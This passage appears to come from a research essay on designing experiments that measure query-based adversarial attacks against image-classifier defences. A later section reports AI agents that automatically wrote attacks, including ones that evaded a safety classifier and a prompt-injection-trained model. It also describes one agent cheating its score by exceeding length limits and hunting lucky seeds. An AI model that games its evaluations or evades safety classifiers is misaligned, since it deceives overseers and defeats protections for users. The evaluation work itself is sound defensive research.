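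The attackers should choose and tune their methods on a separate set of pictures, then keep them unchanged during the main test. For white-box attacks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends counting a picture as a success for the attacker if any of several attacks fools the classifier on it. But with query attacks, every attempt uses queries. Four attacks with 1,000 queries each use 4,000, so an attacker limited to 1,000 would have to divide them among the four.

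If a defence makes random choices, an attacker who sends enough queries may get a wrong label by chance, even though the classifier usually labels that picture correctly. The experimenters should therefore resubmit each final picture, say 20 times, and count a success only if most of the labels are wrong.

### Budgets and the full-knowledge reference

The main result would be a set of graphs, one for each ε, that plot success rate against query budget. Suitable values of ε are 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 12.75/255. RobustBench uses 4/255, and many tests of score-altering defences use 12.75/255 (0.05).

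The experiment needs separate runs for budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, because Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule that depends on the total budget. An attacker who plans for 1,000 queries would shrink them faster than one who plans for 10,000, so the experimenters can't read the whole graph from one long run. Tariolle and Yger kept the budget fixed within each comparison for this reason. The experiment should also count queries rather than steps, since some attacks use more than one query per step.

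If success is still rising at 10,000 queries, the budget is too small to show how high the attack's success rate can go. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off. They also recommend reporting the attacker's computing time, because an attack that saves queries may need far more computation.

Each graph should include the success rate of an attacker with full knowledge. AutoAttack is a good start, and running it at several values of ε is practical. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) does this with 1,024 pictures per model. Against preprocessors and other defences that hide gradients, the experimenters would also need a white-box attack designed for the defence. They should add to the full-knowledge attacker's successes any pictures on which only the query attacks fooled the classifier, since those pictures clearly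 have adversarial examples.

For AAA and other defences that never change a label, the reference is the success rate of a full-knowledge attack on the undefended network, which will be close to 100%.

Two kinds of feedback, three attackers and four values of ε make 24 combinations for each pair of defence and network. With 10,000 queries for each of 5,000 pictures, that is at most 1.2 billion queries. A computer that classifies 2,000 pictures a second would need a week. Getting the defences to work may take longer than attacking them. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences in their 2018 study as evaluating them.

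### How the measures can disagree

Let $S_{\text{van}}$ and $S_{\text{def}}$ be the attack's success rates on the vanilla and defended classifiers, and $S^*_{\text{def}}$ the full-knowledge rate on the defended one. Two useful ratios are

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{def}}}{S_{\text{van}}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = \frac{S_{\text{def}}}{S^*_{\text{def}}} .$$

$R$ is the share of the attack's success against the undefended classifier that remains against the defended one. $F$ is the query attacker's success as a share of the full-knowledge attacker's. The third measure, queries per success, is the total number of queries, including those from failed attacks, divided by the number of successes.

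Here are invented results for 1,000 pictures and a budget of 1,000 queries per picture.

| | Vanilla | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 19% | 19% | 76% |
| Full-knowledge success rate | 100% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| $R$ | – | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| $F$ | 95% | 76% | 19% | 76% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 130 | 60 | 60 | 500 |
| Queries per success, failures included | 183 | 4,323 | 4,323 | 816 |

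Defences A and B have the same $R$. With A, the full-knowledge attacker can't find an adversarial example for most pictures, so a better query attack could gain little. With B, the full-knowledge attacker can find one for every picture, but the query attack misses most of them, so a better query attack might succeed far more often. Defences A and C have the same $F$, but C mainly slows the attack and barely reduces its success rate.

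With A and B, the attack succeeds only on the easiest pictures, so the average number of queries per successful attack falls from 130 to 60 even though attacks haven't become easier. Random scaling had this effect on Square Attack in tests by Dashtbani and colleagues.

The error can also go the other way. Tariolle and Yger improved a version of Square Attack, raising its success rate on an undefended network from 85% to 98%. The median number of queries per success also rose, from 335 to 756, because the improved attack succeeded on harder pictures too. Someone comparing only the medians would conclude that the improved attack was about half as efficient.

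One remedy is to count each failure as if it had used the whole query budget, as Tariolle and Yger do in their "censored mean". Another is to compare only pictures on which both attacks succeeded, but this leaves out the pictures on which the defence worked.

Even queries per success depends on when the attacker gives up. If all the successes against Defence A came within 200 queries, an attacker who stopped there would use 913 queries per success instead of 4,323. The graph of success against query budget avoids this problem because it shows the result for every stopping point.

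### How many pictures are enough?

If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen pictures, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

In Tariolle and Yger's test, Square Attack had a 56% success rate on 50 pictures. The margin of error is 14 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 42% to 70%. With 5,000 pictures, the margin would be 1.4 points.

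Repeating an attack on the same pictures doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of pictures. Djilani and colleagues report that Square Attack succeeds 16.05% of the time against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points, apparently across repeated runs. The margin of error from the choice of pictures is at least 1 point.

Comparing two success rates takes more pictures than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

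$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

pictures. For rates of 30% and 34%, this is about 2,100 per group if the groups contain different pictures.

Using the same pictures for both attacks can reduce the number a great deal. Suppose both attacks fool 27% of the pictures, only the first fools another 3%, and only the second fools another 7%. The rates are again 30% and 34%, but the attacks disagree on only 10% of the pictures. The pictures on which they agree say nothing about which attack is better, so they no longer add noise to the comparison. The number needed is now about

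$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.10}{0.04^2} = 490 .$$

Pairing helps only if the attacks tend to succeed on the same pictures. If their successes were unrelated, the two attacks would have different results on about 44% of the pictures, and the experiment would again need about 2,100 pictures. The overlap is often large. For example, in Tariolle and Yger's test on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, three versions of Square Attack failed on nearly the same set of pictures.

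Pairing is most useful for comparing two attackers on one defence, or two similar defences. It helps little when comparing a defended classifier with an undefended one, because the attack succeeds on almost every image against the undefended classifier, leaving little variation to remove.

With 24 combinations per defence, about one comparison would look significant by chance even if there were no real differences. The experimenters should therefore name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as secondary.

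### Designing an attack for each defence

The attackers who know the design need to use that knowledge well, which designers have often failed to do when testing their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still got past all thirteen defences they examined, using existing techniques and simpler attacks than the designers had tried.

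A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had worked on an earlier defence, as Javeri and colleagues later did when they tested gradient confusion.

Tramèr and colleagues list several recurring themes in their successful attacks. They worked with white-box access, but most of the themes also apply to query attacks:

- Start with the simplest attack and add a complication only when that attack fails. It is easier to find out why a simple attack failed.
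- Attack the whole system, including any preprocessor, unless one part clearly decides the outcome. Complicated defences often depend on one or two components, which the attacker can find by switching the others off.
- Minimise a quantity that really measures progress towards a wrong label. Even a perfect search is useless if the quantity can reach its best value while the label stays correct.
- Try different search methods, including query attacks, and tune each of them.
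- If a defence includes adversarial training, compare it with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations were less robust than the training by itself.

The third rule is especially important when a service controls the scores. In the nine-model vote, for example, the reported margin could fall below zero while the label stayed correct.

The fourth rule matters too, since NES did far better against input noise once Qin and colleagues had tuned its settings.

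The experimenters should publish their initial hypotheses and failed attempts as well as the final attacks, as Tramèr and colleagues did, because a reader can't judge a failed attack without knowing what the attackers tried. They should also send successful attacks to the defenses' designers. When Tramèr and colleagues did this, every designer who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

### Can AI agents design the attacks?

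Designing a separate attack for each defence takes a lot of expert time. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate it. Since then, researchers have built AI agents that read a defence's code, write an attack, run it and revise it.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested such agents on 75 defences for image classifiers: 51 used code from real research projects, and 24 were simplified versions written for a course. The agent had the code and 1,000 images, and was counted as breaking a defence if it cut accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. The attempts cost an average of between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

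The best single model in the first version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defences. In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of them, and that several agents together broke 37%. The same group of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences.

The agents often failed for reasons unrelated to security. They worked in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable so that it has a usable gradient, test a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps. The table shows how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet got with the 51 real defences.

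| Step | Defences that reached it | Defences lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture | 31 | 20 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 | 9 |
| One-step attack | 13 | 9 |
| Many-step attack | 11 | 2 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before any attack began. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. But some failures were closer to the problem Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. When a defence hid its gradient and the many-step attack stalled, the agent never found the right fix.

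A query attack needs only the first step because it doesn't use a gradient. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks can often break defences in their collection. Agents might therefore find query attacks easier to write than white-box ones, at least against defences that only hide gradients. Agents would still need to understand how a defence works if it distorts scores or tracks queries.

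Later agents improved the attack methods. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents more than 30 published methods for attacking language models and asked them to write better ones. Each method searches for a short string of text that makes the model produce a chosen output. The attacker has the model's weights, so these methods are not query attacks.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agents' best method evaded it on 80% of 40 new harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best published method. Another target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, was adversarially trained against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The agents' best methods succeeded on 100% of 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning.

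*Claudini* describes this research by agents as an automated form of adaptive attack. That fits the first test, in which the agents worked on the target directly. In the second, they developed their methods on unrelated models and never used SecAlign or its design, so the attack wasn't adaptive by Athalye and colleagues' definition. The result shows how weak the published attacks were, but not that agents can work out how to get past a particular defence.

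The agents mostly combined and tuned existing methods, and did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. The direction-switching rule that defeated AAA is that kind of idea, so an agent with a library of query attacks might well have found it.

*AutoDojo* (2026) automatically generates attacks against ten defences for AI agents that use language models, and found that tests with fixed attacks often overestimate how well the defences work. This is more evidence that automated attackers can find weaknesses that standard tests miss, although these defences are very different from those for image classifiers.

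Taken literally, the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated is now wrong. Agents have written successful attacks on real defences without a human choosing each strategy, though people designed the four steps the agents followed. The agents still had to tailor their attacks to each defence, so Tramèr and colleagues were right that one fixed attack isn't enough. The models might have seen published attacks on some of the *AutoAdvExBench* defences in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because giving an agent the published attack didn't significantly improve its success rate.

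The experiment should use both human experts and current agents, which are much more capable than those of 2025. A separate program should count the queries, enforce ε and test the final attack on pictures that the agent has never seen, because agents can cheat on their scores. In one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements, then cheated by lengthening the text beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds. Its score on the training task improved, but the attack did no better on new targets.

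### Deciding in advance what would count as an answer

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for a different kind of defence and specifies in advance how to interpret the result. If the defences hold under a strong adaptive attack, they are better than the previous generation, and if they fail, the field has repeated its earlier mistake. Without a similar rule for the gray-box experiment, researchers can choose whichever ε or measure supports the answer they prefer.

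For query attacks, the main comparison could use an ε of 4/255 and 10,000 queries. The organisers would use whichever of the three attackers was most successful on the tuning pictures at those settings. The answer for each defence would depend on $R$, the share of the attacker's success against the undefended classifier that remains against the defended one.

| Answer | Result required |
|---|---|
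| Yes, the attacks still work | The whole 95% confidence interval for $R$ is above 50% |
| No, they mostly fail | The whole interval is below 25%, the attackers broke the control, and doubling the query budget adds less than 2 points to the success rate |
| Undecided | Anything else |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance matters more than their exact values. The requirements for "no" are stricter because one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas a low success rate could be the attackers' fault.

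$F$ would then show how likely a "no" is to hold against better query attacks. In the invented example, defence A's "no" would probably hold, because even the full-knowledge attacker usually fails. Defence B has the same $R$, but a better search would overturn its "no". A low $F$ is less worrying for stateful defences, which are meant to stop the search, not to remove the adversarial examples.

### What a failed attack can't show

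Anyone can check a successful attack by sending the altered picture to the classifier. A failed attack is much harder to interpret. If an attack fails on all of 1,000 pictures, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than about 0.3% of similar pictures, but we can't infer how a different attack would do.

How much a failure means depends on how often the attackers break defences that have a weakness. Suppose nine in ten new defences can be broken, and the attackers succeed against 40% of those. After they fail against a new defence, the chance that it can be broken is still

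$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1} = 84\% .$$

If the attackers could break 95% of the breakable defences, a defence they failed to break would still have a 31% chance of being breakable. The control defence helps the organisers estimate the attackers' success rate, and several controls with different weaknesses would give a better estimate than one.

Mistakes in the code can also make an attack fail. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) shows that fixing a bug in one line of Sabre, a defence from 2024, broke the defence. The original results contained a warning, because accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after a single step of a simpler attack. The designers tried no adaptive, gradient-free or label-only attack. They also reported 30% accuracy for a competing adversarially trained network whose true accuracy was above 90%, which made their own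 defence look better.

A proof of robustness, like the one a certified defence provides, doesn't depend on the attackers' skill. On the graphs, it would add an upper limit on attack success, above the full-knowledge reference. Suppose the full-knowledge attack succeeds on 40% of the pictures and a proof rules out adversarial examples for another 45%. Then between 40% and 55% of the pictures must have an adversarial example, and further attacks could raise the success rate by at most 15 percentage points.

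Proofs have limits too. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that they usually cover only the specific images checked and don't guarantee anything about others. The paper also found that the best defences without proofs often seemed far more robust than those with them. These proofs also can't help with defences that leave adversarial examples in place and try to make them hard to find. For those, the owner would need a proof that every attack takes more queries than the service allows, and no such proof exists for a large image classifier.
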